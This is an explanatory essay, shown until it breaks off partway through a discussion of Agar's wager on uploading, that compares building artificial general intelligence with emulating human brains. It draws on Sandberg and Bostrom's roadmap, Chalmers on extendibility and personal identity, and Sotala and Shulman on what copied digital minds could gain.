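# Whether to Build Artificial General Intelligence or to Emulate Human Brains

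## The two goals and what it means to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and whole brain emulation are two proposed ways to get a general intelligence into a computer. AGI is an artificial system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, and most people pursuing it design or train software without copying a brain. Whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, learn and behave as that person would. Writers call the running copy an emulation, an upload or an "em". Emulation is much less advanced than designed AI. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists expect to need a few more decades.

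Some researchers argue that AGI is the better goal because a copied person would add little in the long run. Others would rather see emulation arrive first, usually for safety reasons, and some want emulation for its own sake, regardless of what happens in AI.

### From a brain to a program

The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It divides the emulation of a particular brain into three steps: scanning the brain's structure in detail, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model. The model would be so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain.

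Irena Novak is an imaginary concert pianist who has played Schubert's last sonata in public for forty years. She also teaches and keeps a diary. When she was nine, she lost her place in a school recital, and she has never told anyone about it or written it down.

To scan Irena's brain, a team would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The images must show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next. The workshop's participants settled on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. This kind of mapping destroys the brain, so with present methods the team could scan her only after her death. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who surveyed the field seventeen years after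 the roadmap in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that researchers need recordings of neural activity from the living brain, since wiring alone does not reveal how strongly or how often each neuron fires.

Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces every neuron through the stack of slices, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates numbers such as the strength of each connection. One product is a connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which. A connectome doesn't show how neurons behave or change, so the team also needs equations for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, and update rules, the biological rules by which neurons and their connections change with experience over minutes, days and years. Without the update rules, the result is a frozen emulation. A frozen Irena might play the Schubert,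 but she could not learn a new piece or remember who had come to hear her.

The last step is to run the model on a machine with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth. Irena would also need a simulated or robotic body and something to play on.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a team could do all this without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. The team would need a database of low-level facts and the rules that determine how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next, though it would not need to know why Irena's circuits produce her particular phrasing. But Sandberg and Bostrom add that somebody has to know enough about function to decide which data matter and to tell whether the finished model works.

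Sandberg and Bostrom also grade success, from a list of the brain's parts to a model that counts as the same person. Two of the middle grades matter most for the comparison with AGI. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and retains most of that brain's memories and skills. The three higher grades are an emulation that could hold down Irena's job, one that is conscious as she was, and one that is Irena, still alive. They largely set those three aside as hard to test and partly philosophical.

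### What an emulation is not

In everyday speech "emulate" and "simulate" mean much the same. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them with a small piece of mathematics. Describe the original system by a state *x* that changes according to some dynamics *f* under inputs *I*, and that produces outputs *O* through a function *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state *X*, dynamics *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* also equals *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation therefore produces matching outputs by the same internal process, at whatever level of detail its builders have chosen.

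No brain model could meet the strict version for long, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own background noise. By this test, the emulated Irena has to play tonight's recital in a way the biological Irena might have, even if it isn't exactly how she would have.

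A generic brain simulation fails this test because it has no particular person to be faithful to. The largest so far ran at Fudan University in China in 2024. It simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The broad layout of the wiring came from an MRI scan of one researcher's head. Such a scan cannot show single cells, so the team guessed the connections between neurons. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Even a far better version, one that reached the species-generic grade, could learn the piano but would have none of Irena's forty years with the Schubert.

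Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, is further from her still. Engineers take a few working principles from brains and build them into a system of their own design. They might learn from Irena and a hundred other musicians how the brain keeps time, then build a machine that plays more evenly than any of them without copying any of their brains. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, places generic brain simulation between brain-inspired AI and emulation, and observes that brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding, while emulation requires more understanding of detail. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats "partial brain emulation" as another name for brain-inspired AI, but Sandberg and Bostrom use the term more usefully, for a faithful model of a piece of a brain, such as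 Irena's auditory cortex.

Today, people are most likely to confuse an emulation with a language model that imitates someone. A company could train one on Irena's diary, letters and interviews, and it might produce paragraphs that her students would take for hers. Zanichelli and colleagues use almost the same example to explain what a simulation is. If someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory if the brain still held it, or report that there was none. So only the emulation could tell anyone about the school recital, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. People with many different brains could have written the same pages.

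Experiments with such imitations partly support this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave language models rich data about individuals and had them predict those individuals' answers to new questions. Accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, and the detailed personal data did not significantly improve on a basic demographic description. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar with personality questionnaires. Many of the models stayed close to people's typical answers, which keeps the average error low without capturing any individual, and the best exceptions held only for certain models and traits.

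The models in these tests worked from questionnaires and short texts, and a lifetime of recordings might give better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) favours such richer data but concedes that no set of inputs captures a whole person. How much the missing parts matter depends on what the imitation is used for. A student who wants a comment on her pedalling, for example, may be quite content with it.

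Emulations can be confused with what Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick call a "digital twin brain". The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that a digital twin brain represents a specific living person and keeps changing as new measurements of that person arrive. An emulation also represents a specific person, but it isn't updated with new measurements, and the emulated Irena would have experiences of her own from the first minute she ran.

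### One mind, and general intelligence

AGI is harder to define. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and notes that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects eight definitions from the forecasting literature. Some are economic, such as the ability to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Others concern mental abilities. The most exact of these, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is that an AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, weights them equally, and adapts the tests psychologists give to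 people.

In AI research, "narrow" usually describes a system's range of tasks, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale that runs up to a system able to perform every human cognitive task. A project to emulate Irena is narrow in a different sense, because the team aims at one existing mind and has to reproduce it as it is, including her gifts, her habits and her dislike of Liszt. The resulting emulation would still have a wide range of abilities. Irena can argue, plan a tour, comfort a nervous pupil and learn Portuguese, and a faithful copy could too.

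Whether that makes her copy an AGI depends on the definition. The copy would do well on the measure of Hendrycks and colleagues, though it might lose points on calculus. A frozen copy could never pass, because one of the ten abilities tested is storing new long-term memories, and it would score zero on that. GPT-5 also scored zero on that ability in 2025, and 57 percent overall. The copy would not meet the economic definitions at first, because one pianist cannot do most of the work in an economy. To meet them, a project would have to emulate people from many professions, or make many copies of a few people and retrain them. Eth counts emulation as a form of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues list it as an alternative pathway to AGI. Both are right if "general" means able to learn almost anything a person can learn.

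So the choice between AGI and emulation is partly a choice between two ways to get a general intelligence. Somebody who does not mind whose intelligence it is can ask which way is quicker, cheaper or less dangerous, and may lose interest in the slower one once the other has succeeded. But the two can also serve different goals. Sandberg and Bostrom's reasons for wanting emulation include back-up copies of particular people, a test bed for neuroscience, and evidence on old questions about mind and identity. If Irena's family wants Irena, a designed AI is no substitute, even if it plays better than she did.

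*AI-GAs* (2019), a paper about having algorithms generate general AI, calls copying the brain the "mimic path" and doubts that it will be the fastest route, because those who follow it give up the efficiency that comes from abstraction. It adds that producing general AI is not their only goal, and that people would still want to know how human intelligence works even if a quite different machine reached general intelligence first. An argument that AGI will come sooner than emulation may therefore decide the question for someone who wanted emulation as a safer first general intelligence, without changing the reasons that the neuroscientist and Irena's family have for wanting it.

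### The standards of comparison

The people who argue about this come from several fields and do not read much of each other's work. AI researchers mostly treat emulation as a slow competitor, neuroscientists care about the models and what they would explain, and philosophers ask whether the copy would be conscious or the same person as the original. People who work on the risks of advanced AI want to know whether emulation would lower them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are trying to build emulations.

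Between them they judge the two goals by six standards:

- What the result can do. This covers the abilities of the first working system and also how far its successors could improve. Eth expects a higher ceiling for designed AI, because the architecture of the human brain constrains any copy of it.
- What it costs, both to create the first one and to run each one after that.
- Whether anyone can build it. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had the better-defined goal, since AI then had no clear measure of how far off success was.
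- Whether it is safe. The profile of the subject by a careers-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, suggests that an emulation might inherit human motives and be easier to understand than other AI. It also points out that humans can be selfish and cruel.
- What the research sets loose on the way. Brain data gathered for emulation could help someone else to build brain-inspired AI. And if emulation comes first and more capable designed AI follows, the world goes through two dangerous transitions.
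- Whom it benefits. The candidates include patients, scientists, the person copied and everyone who has to live alongside the result. They may also include the emulation itself, whose moral status Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, raise as an open question.

People can agree on all six and still rank the goals differently because they have different periods in mind. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, is mainly about whether emulations could reduce risk while AGI first arrives and superintelligence (an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field) is being developed. It leaves aside what emulations might contribute later, for instance as a record of what human values were. The claim that a copied person adds little is about that later period, so a finding that emulation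 will come too late to make AI safer would not affect it.

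## The argument that copying a person has limited long-run value

Suppose that the project to emulate Irena Novak succeeds completely. The world then has one more fine pianist, who plays as well as Irena did and dislikes Liszt as much. Suppose instead that engineers build an AGI about as able as Irena. They can go on to build a better one, and a later version may surpass every human being. The argument for preferring AGI takes five steps:

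1. A faithful copy of a person has that person's abilities and that person's limits.
2. The world already has billions of minds with roughly those abilities and limits.
3. A designed intelligence has no ceiling at the human level, and engineers can keep improving it.
4. In the long run, most of the value of intelligent machines depends on what they can do above the human level.
5. So AGI is a better goal than whole brain emulation.

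This is a reconstruction. Its parts come from several writers, none of whom puts them together in this form.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to make "artificial general intelligence" a common phrase, gave practical reasons for not working on copying minds. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), he called it "a somewhat separate project from AGI" and said he was not pursuing it because no scanner could capture an individual brain with high accuracy in both space and time, which left researchers without data to experiment with. He also said that neuroscience was too unfinished to guide the design of AI. Like proponents of this argument, he wanted to build a machine as smart as a human that could then go further. But he never called a copied mind worthless, and he counted copying as one possible path to human-level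 AGI.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, comes closer to the premise about the long run. In organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that AIs will spread from the biosphere through the solar system and the galaxy, and that humans will not be able to follow. If he is right, one more pianist on Earth matters very little. But it doesn't follow from his prediction that the spread of AIs would be good.

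The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-developed account of why copying and designing might differ in how far they can go.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that if there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it, people will soon be able to extend that method, and extending it will yield AI+. He concludes that there will be AI+ soon after AI, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops this.

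An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Given that definition, only the claim that an extendible method will produce AI needs defence. Chalmers points out that some ways of making intelligence are not extendible. Having a baby is the usual way to make a human-level intelligence, but couples who became better at conceiving would not have more intelligent children. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might one day change this.

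He then cautiously puts brain emulation in the same class, calling it "not obviously extendible", because beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems. Before that point, a crude emulation of Irena might barely speak, and a sharper scan would make it more intelligent. But once the copy behaves as she did, doubling the microscope's resolution can only make it more like her.

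Machine learning does not aim to copy a person. Engineers who have trained one system can change the learning algorithm or extend the training, and Chalmers expects that doing so would soon take them from AI to AI+. He expects the same of artificial evolution, in which a program varies and selects candidate systems, and of hand-written programs, since nearly every program ever written has had room for improvement.

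Chalmers concludes, more firmly than he began, that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+", but he describes several ways it could help. Emulated brains running on faster hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than biological people could. Researchers might also modify emulations to make them more intelligent, or learn how thinking works from brain simulations. He judges that a nonextendible method such as emulation would probably be a great help in finding an extendible one, so quoting him for the view that emulation cannot help produce AI+ omits half of the passage.

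Extendibility is also a property of a method, and a method that cannot be extended may still produce something that can improve, as ordinary reproduction produces children who learn at school. An emulation made by an ordinary scan might learn, run faster or be altered. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes scanning a brain into a computer and then enhancing it as one way for people to match nonbiological systems. He treats such enhancement as a separate path that supplements emulation. Someone who counts it as part of the emulation project will think the project less limited than he does, though they may agree with him about every fact.

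The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method of designing AI is extendible without limit. *The Singularity: A Reply* answers that getting from AI to AI+ takes only a small, finite amount of extendibility. That is enough to show that AI can exceed the human level, but not that it can reach the galaxy-wide intelligences Schmidhuber predicts. To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He concedes that it might fail. In his example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence allows only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded over any number of generations, these gains never exceed about 21 percent.

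Intelligence well above the human level seems possible. Chace writes in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel thinks of an infinitely general AI as one that could achieve any computable reward function in any computable environment. Human generality looks modest by that standard, though the definition describes an ideal without explaining how to reach it. AI systems have already settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so in at least one field designed AI has gone beyond what people had managed. The premise that designed intelligence has no ceiling at the human level is therefore well supported, but it does not imply unlimited improvement.

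### What a running copy could gain

The premise that a copy keeps its original's limits is more doubtful. An emulated Irena would be a computer program, and programs have advantages that a human pianist lacks. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys them for emulations and AGIs together. Any working copy would have some of these advantages. Others require somebody to understand the mind well enough to change it, and a team can scan and run a brain without that understanding.

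Once the team has copied Irena, it can speed her up without knowing why her circuits work. If the team moves the program to a processor that carries out each step twice as fast, Irena experiences two seconds for every second that passes outside. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month each year. These gains depend on serial speed, the rate at which one step follows another. But recent improvements in computing have come largely from running more processors side by side, which helps only with work that can be divided into parts.

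Copying is just as simple. A human child takes nine months to be born and then two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites an American estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising one to the age of 18. A second emulated Irena needs only hardware, and she starts with forty years of experience with Schubert. The team could also save her state when she was rested and keen, and start from that state for each job.

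Enlarging a copied mind is harder. Extra parallel hardware could in principle act like a bigger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. Sotala notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, which suggests that more capacity would help. But a copied brain has the circuits that the original brain developed. Engineers who wanted to add a billion neurons to Irena's would have to decide what each one should connect to, because her scan doesn't contain that information.

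Skills would be similarly hard to share between emulations. If one digital mind could pack a skill into a self-contained module, every other mind could install it, and nobody would need to learn it again. That is easy to imagine with designed software, but Irena's trill probably depends on many parts of her brain and on habits that fit her own hands. To give it to the emulation of a beginner, a team would have to find the trill in Irena's brain and work out how to express it in the wiring of the beginner's. Two recent copies of Irena would have much more similar brains, but they would have little to teach each other.

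Adding a new mental module takes even more knowledge. Sotala borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a "codic cortex" for reading computer code. Human vision recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. A mind with a codic cortex would see just as directly that two differently written programs produce the same series of numbers. Engineers would need to know both what the module should detect and how to connect it to the rest of the mind.

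A digital mind might also rewrite the procedures it already uses. An AGI that runs a standard algorithm could replace it after finding a better version in a paper. Such replacements can matter more than hardware. Sotala reports that performance on one production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with better machines contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. The emulated Irena has no list of algorithms to consult, only billions of simulated neurons and the equations that govern them. A mind that can edit its own motives may also edit them badly. An emulation grieving for dead friends might give itself the delusion that they were alive, and then not want to be cured.

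Sotala names the advantages that depend, to differing degrees, on minds being easy to understand and modify. They include greater parallel power, new modules, skill transfer, freedom from biases, better communication and perfect cooperation. Engineers can design an AGI to be easy to modify, and it may read its own design documents. He thinks emulations may be harder to modify, especially if the brain is still poorly understood when the first one runs.

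Engineers could speed up and copy an emulation without understanding how intelligence works, but most ways to make it smarter require that understanding, which they could also use to design an AI from scratch. This is a problem for people who favor emulation because it requires little theory.

A running emulation might itself supply the knowledge. According to The New Atlantis (2009), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Chalmers at the 2009 Singularity Summit that engineering an emulation is what will allow people to understand intelligence. The magazine's writer asked how it would, since copying something at a very low level need not reveal its higher-level structure. Chalmers thinks that brute-force emulation could come first and theory later, once people can easily experiment on the result. These experiments would certainly be better than any that neuroscientists can do now, because researchers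 could record every neuron, change one connection, restart the brain from the same instant and compare the results. But complete access does not guarantee understanding. AI researchers can read every number inside a language model and still cannot fully explain how it works.

Researchers could improve an emulation by trial and error, without a theory. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines thousands or millions of copies of one person going through different kinds of education, or running on software that mimics the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. The researchers test them all, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. Shulman expects that most alterations to the software would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and that a few might make it more productive. The moral harm could be enormous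 if the copies have experiences. But because such a programme varies and selects minds, it is a form of artificial evolution, which Chalmers counts among the methods likely to be extendible. It differs from other evolutionary searches in starting with a human brain instead of something simpler. So even by Chalmers's classification, an emulation could be the starting point of an extendible method.

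### A thousand copies of one mathematician

Setting aside hardware costs, suppose a team makes 1,000 copies of Tomasz Wilk, an imaginary number theorist, and runs each at five times human speed. The copies do 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 person-years of work every calendar year, as much as 125 mathematicians do in forty-year careers.

That much number theory weakens the premise that the world already has billions of such minds, because very few people can do what Wilk does, and training another takes decades with no guarantee of success. The value of a copy depends on how rare the original person's abilities are and on when the work gets done. If a problem needs an answer by a certain date, 5,000 person-years of work this year may be worth far more than the same amount spread over a century. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about a plan to emulate researchers who work on alignment,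 the problem of making AI pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and to run them faster than biological people.

How much the copies achieve depends on how well the work divides. If Wilk wants to check ten thousand separate cases, each copy can take ten of them. But many proofs have a core in which each idea depends on the last. Sotala introduces a formula for this from computing, Amdahl's law, and it applies to people as well as processors. If a fraction *f* of a task can be divided among *n* workers, then the whole task goes faster by a factor of

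1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a proof would take the biological Wilk 50 years, and nine tenths of the work can be divided among copies. With *n* = 1,000, the formula gives a speedup of 9.9, and running the copies at five times human speed raises it to about 50, so they finish in roughly one year. They spend nearly all of that year on the five person-years of work that must be done in order, and about three days on the other 45. Another thousand copies would save less than two days.

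This is still a fiftyfold gain, and a team with more copies can take on larger problems as well as finish the old ones sooner. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that in practice the divisible part of a problem is usually what grows as people add data.

The copies also have the same training. They have read the same books, admire the same proofs and gave up on the same approaches in graduate school. A reader commenting on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* expects copies to duplicate one another's research because they have the same interests, and warns that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". The example is unfair to Einstein, who helped found quantum physics, but the worry is reasonable.

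Suppose that solving a problem requires one unusual idea, and that a typical number theorist has a 1 percent chance of finding it. If 1,000 of them think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. Suppose that Wilk also has a 1 percent chance, because there is a 5 percent chance that his training and habits put the idea within his reach. If they do, he and each of his copies have a 20 percent chance of finding it. A thousand copies will almost certainly find the idea if it is within reach and will certainly miss it otherwise, so their combined chance is about 5 percent. That is five times Wilk's chance alone, compared with a nearly hundredfold increase from 1,000 independent number theorists.

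Shared blind spots are a weakness of copying only one person, and a sensible project would copy more than one. If the team scans fifty mathematicians with independent blind spots and runs twenty copies of each, the chance of success is about 92 percent under the same assumptions. Alternatively, the team can have Wilk's copies learn different things. At five times human speed, a copy could study topology for ten years of its own time in two calendar years, and it might then have quite different ideas about what is worth trying.

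Variety does not help with a problem that no human could understand in any amount of time, just as no number of mice could do algebra. It is hard to say how many important problems are like that, because groups of people have gone so far beyond what any one person could do. Chalmers reports the economist Robin Hanson's observation that the intelligence of human communities has grown over the last 100,000 years by something like the difference between a mouse and a human. Chalmers replies that ordinary cultural growth is too slow to repeat this within a few centuries. But he is talking about biological people, and a society of fast emulations would experience a century in twenty of our years. So the copies might achieve a great deal that looks superhuman from outside, without any one of them understanding anything that Wilk could not have understood.

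Sped-up emulations would still not be AI+ by Chalmers's definitions, because he stipulates that speed without any other relevant change does not count as intelligence. The stipulation keeps his argument clear, but people who want a disease cured may not care whether the cure came from one superhuman mind or from 5,000 person-years of human thought.

### Copies that act as one body

Ordinary organisations waste much of what their members could do, because people have their own interests and each member of a large group has a reason to let the others do the work. Shulman argues that copies of one person could largely avoid this waste. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

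The arrangement is productive because the copies are willing to be deleted. A superorganism made from Wilk would save his state when he was at his best, start a fresh copy from it for each short task and delete the copy afterward, so that no computing power was used to run a tired or bored Wilk. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. Longer jobs need further snapshots, taken after a copy has learned what the job requires. Because every copy starts from the same state, the group can also test that state's loyalties exhaustively and then rely on every copy. Replacing the copies regularly keeps their values from drifting.

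Some people might agree to such a life. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted as no worse than forgetting an evening, provided a copy from the night before carried on. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A project could choose people who already hold one of these views, and competition would then favour groups of their copies.

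Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that the gains are so large. If all the copies are short-lived and come from one central mind, there will be much less innovation. If they live longer and adapt to different tasks, it may be hard to merge what they have learned back into a single mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits cheaply, especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before it is copied. He does expect many workers in the same line of work to be copies of one highly trained person, and to cooperate a little better as a result.

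Hanson's objection is strongest when applied to research. Shulman's copies can trust each other because they are the same, and they stay the same because the group keeps resetting them. Those resets would also keep Wilk's copies from diverging in ways that might cure their shared blind spots. A superorganism could be very good at checking ten thousand cases, but it would be unlikely to produce unusual ideas. Sotala considers looser arrangements, in which minds join and exchange thoughts directly, but those again require knowing how to connect one brain to another.

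### Whether more intelligence means more value

The remaining premise is that long-run value depends mostly on what lies above the human level. Unlike the earlier premises, which concern what emulations and designed AI could do, this one concerns what would be worth having, so no finding about capability can establish it.

This argument has merit. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances as possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Human-level minds might achieve some of this with enough time, and a thousand emulated mathematicians or doctors running at high speed would have more time than we do. But it would be odd to assume that everything worth discovering is within human understanding, and faithful copies of people could not discover whatever is beyond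 it, however many there were.

However, Chalmers's list of dangers is just as long, beginning with the end of the human race, and the same intelligence could produce both the dangers and the benefits. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, likewise argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Sotala adopts a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. Both outcomes are possible because this definition doesn't specify the goals. A superintelligence that wanted only to fill the galaxy with recordings of Schubert's last sonata would be extremely good at doing so, but even Irena would not consider the result a good future.

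Chalmers leaves open whether wisdom or happiness would grow along with intelligence. An explosion in the ability to design machines would increase another capacity only if the two are correlated, which he finds more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He adds that designers who are not happy themselves might still be able to create happy minds if they wanted to.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating what we care about. Under the premise, such a future would be very good, since nearly everything in it is above the human level. That seems to me a strong reason to reject the premise in its present form.

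In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber expects physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals spread, and says that the survivors will define which values were good. But if the survivors' values are good by definition, a universe where emulated people survived would be as good as one where superintelligences did, and nobody would have a reason to prefer AGI.

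Emulation does not settle whose values will guide the future either. A copy of Irena starts with her values, which may or may not make it safer than a designed AI, and a million copies would multiply the influence of her opinions. Shulman warns that saved copies could staff the army and police of a permanent totalitarian state. He also fears that competition would push emulations to make risky changes to their own minds, until what remained had no value by the standards of earlier humans and emulations. He advises choosing and testing the first emulations with great care.

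Of the four premises, the one about designed intelligence holds up best. The premise that a copy shares its original's limits is true when the copy starts running. It remains true of what any single copy can understand until somebody finds a way to alter the copy, by theory or by trial and error. The existence of billions of human minds is a weak reason to dismiss copies of the rarest ones. The premise about long-run value should be qualified to say that intelligence above the human level is worth a great deal if its goals are good.

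With that condition added, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that designing AI is a more direct way to get intelligence far above the human level than copying people, which is at most a way to begin. To conclude that AGI is the better aim, we would also have to expect that its makers can give it good goals and that emulations would do little to help them do so.

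## What emulation offers that AGI does not

Even if designed AI is the better way to get intelligence beyond the human level, people may want emulation for other reasons. Someone may want to go on living after their body fails, and a neurologist may want to test a treatment on an emulated human brain before giving it to a patient. Greater intelligence might help them both, but only indirectly.

### Whether Irena would survive

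Irena survives through emulation only if the emulation is conscious and is the same person as her. Chalmers argues for both, but is more confident that it would be conscious.

Biological theories of consciousness hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalist theories hold that a system's causal organisation determines whether it is conscious, so a computer organised like a brain would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He grants that nobody knows how a silicon chip could be conscious, but says the same is true of a neuron. He imagines surgeons replacing a brain piece by piece with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the old parts did. If they did this to Irena, she would keep playing as before and reporting that she heard the music, even when her whole brain was electronic.

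Her consciousness must then have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed. If it vanished suddenly, we could divide that step into smaller ones until a single neuron, or part of one, made the difference between rich experience and none. If it faded, Irena at some point heard only some of the harmony while sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that her consciousness would stay. Since the finished electronic brain has the same organisation as a perfect emulation, he expects the emulation to be conscious too. He assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do.

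Not everyone accepts this. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* summarises the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that consciousness is a property of living systems and not of computation. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) takes the fading case seriously. He compares it to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name, so that she never fails at anything and never notices the loss. The comparison is imperfect, because the patient's brain is working badly and Irena's would be working as well as ever, but it helps us imagine someone losing experience without noticing.

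Even a conscious copy of Irena might not be her, just as a perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences and still be a different person. Chalmers sets out two arguments that lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, a team scans Irena without harming her. She would still be alive, and most people would say that the copy was not Irena and had no claim on her house. It is hard to see why destroying her brain during the scan would make the copy Irena.

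Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1 percent of Irena's brain each month for 100 months. She is surely still Irena after the first month, and no later month seems different, so she is still Irena at the end. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing some small part of her brain killed her, and if the steps were finer, that part could be a single neuron. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, then minutes, then seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, and it seems odd that she would survive every case but that one.

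Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the first argument by treating the harmless scan as a division, in which Irena survives as both successors without being strictly identical to either. A pessimist, he thinks, should answer the second by saying that a person survives the change of brain because of the intermediate stages. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain. He would gladly undergo gradual replacement, which he regards as the safest method. In the 2009 survey he cites, 31 percent of philosophers were less hopeful and leaned towards calling teletransportation death.

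His best case is for gradual replacement, which nobody can yet carry out. The team in the emulation roadmap would instead slice Irena's brain after her death. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods are equivalent with respect to identity. That would help Irena if gradual replacement preserves identity. But someone already convinced that slicing ends her life could use the same equivalence to conclude that gradual replacement would end it too.

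### Agar's wager

Agar doesn't try to settle whether uploading works. He argues that it is a bad bet even for someone who thinks it probably does. He names the bet "Searle's Wager", after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. Irena would face four possible outcomes:

| | The upload is conscious and is Irena | The upload is not conscious |
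|---|---|---|
| **Irena declines** | She lives, with whatever enhancements a biological brain allows | She lives, with the same enhancements |
| **Irena uploads, destroying her brain** | She lives, with much greater enhancements | She is dead |

She cannot find out in advance by asking people who have already uploaded, because on Searle's view unconscious copies would claim to be conscious just as convincingly as conscious ones would.

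Agar takes someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think, and contends that the remaining 20 percent is enough to make uploading irrational. Whether it is depends on what she stands to gain. Let *p* be the probability that uploading works, *U* the value of her life as an upload and *B* the value of the biological life she would give up, and count death as zero. Uploading has the higher expected value if

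p × U > B

With *p* at 0.8, the wager fails unless a successful upload (*U*) is worth more than 1.25 times as much as staying biological (*B*).

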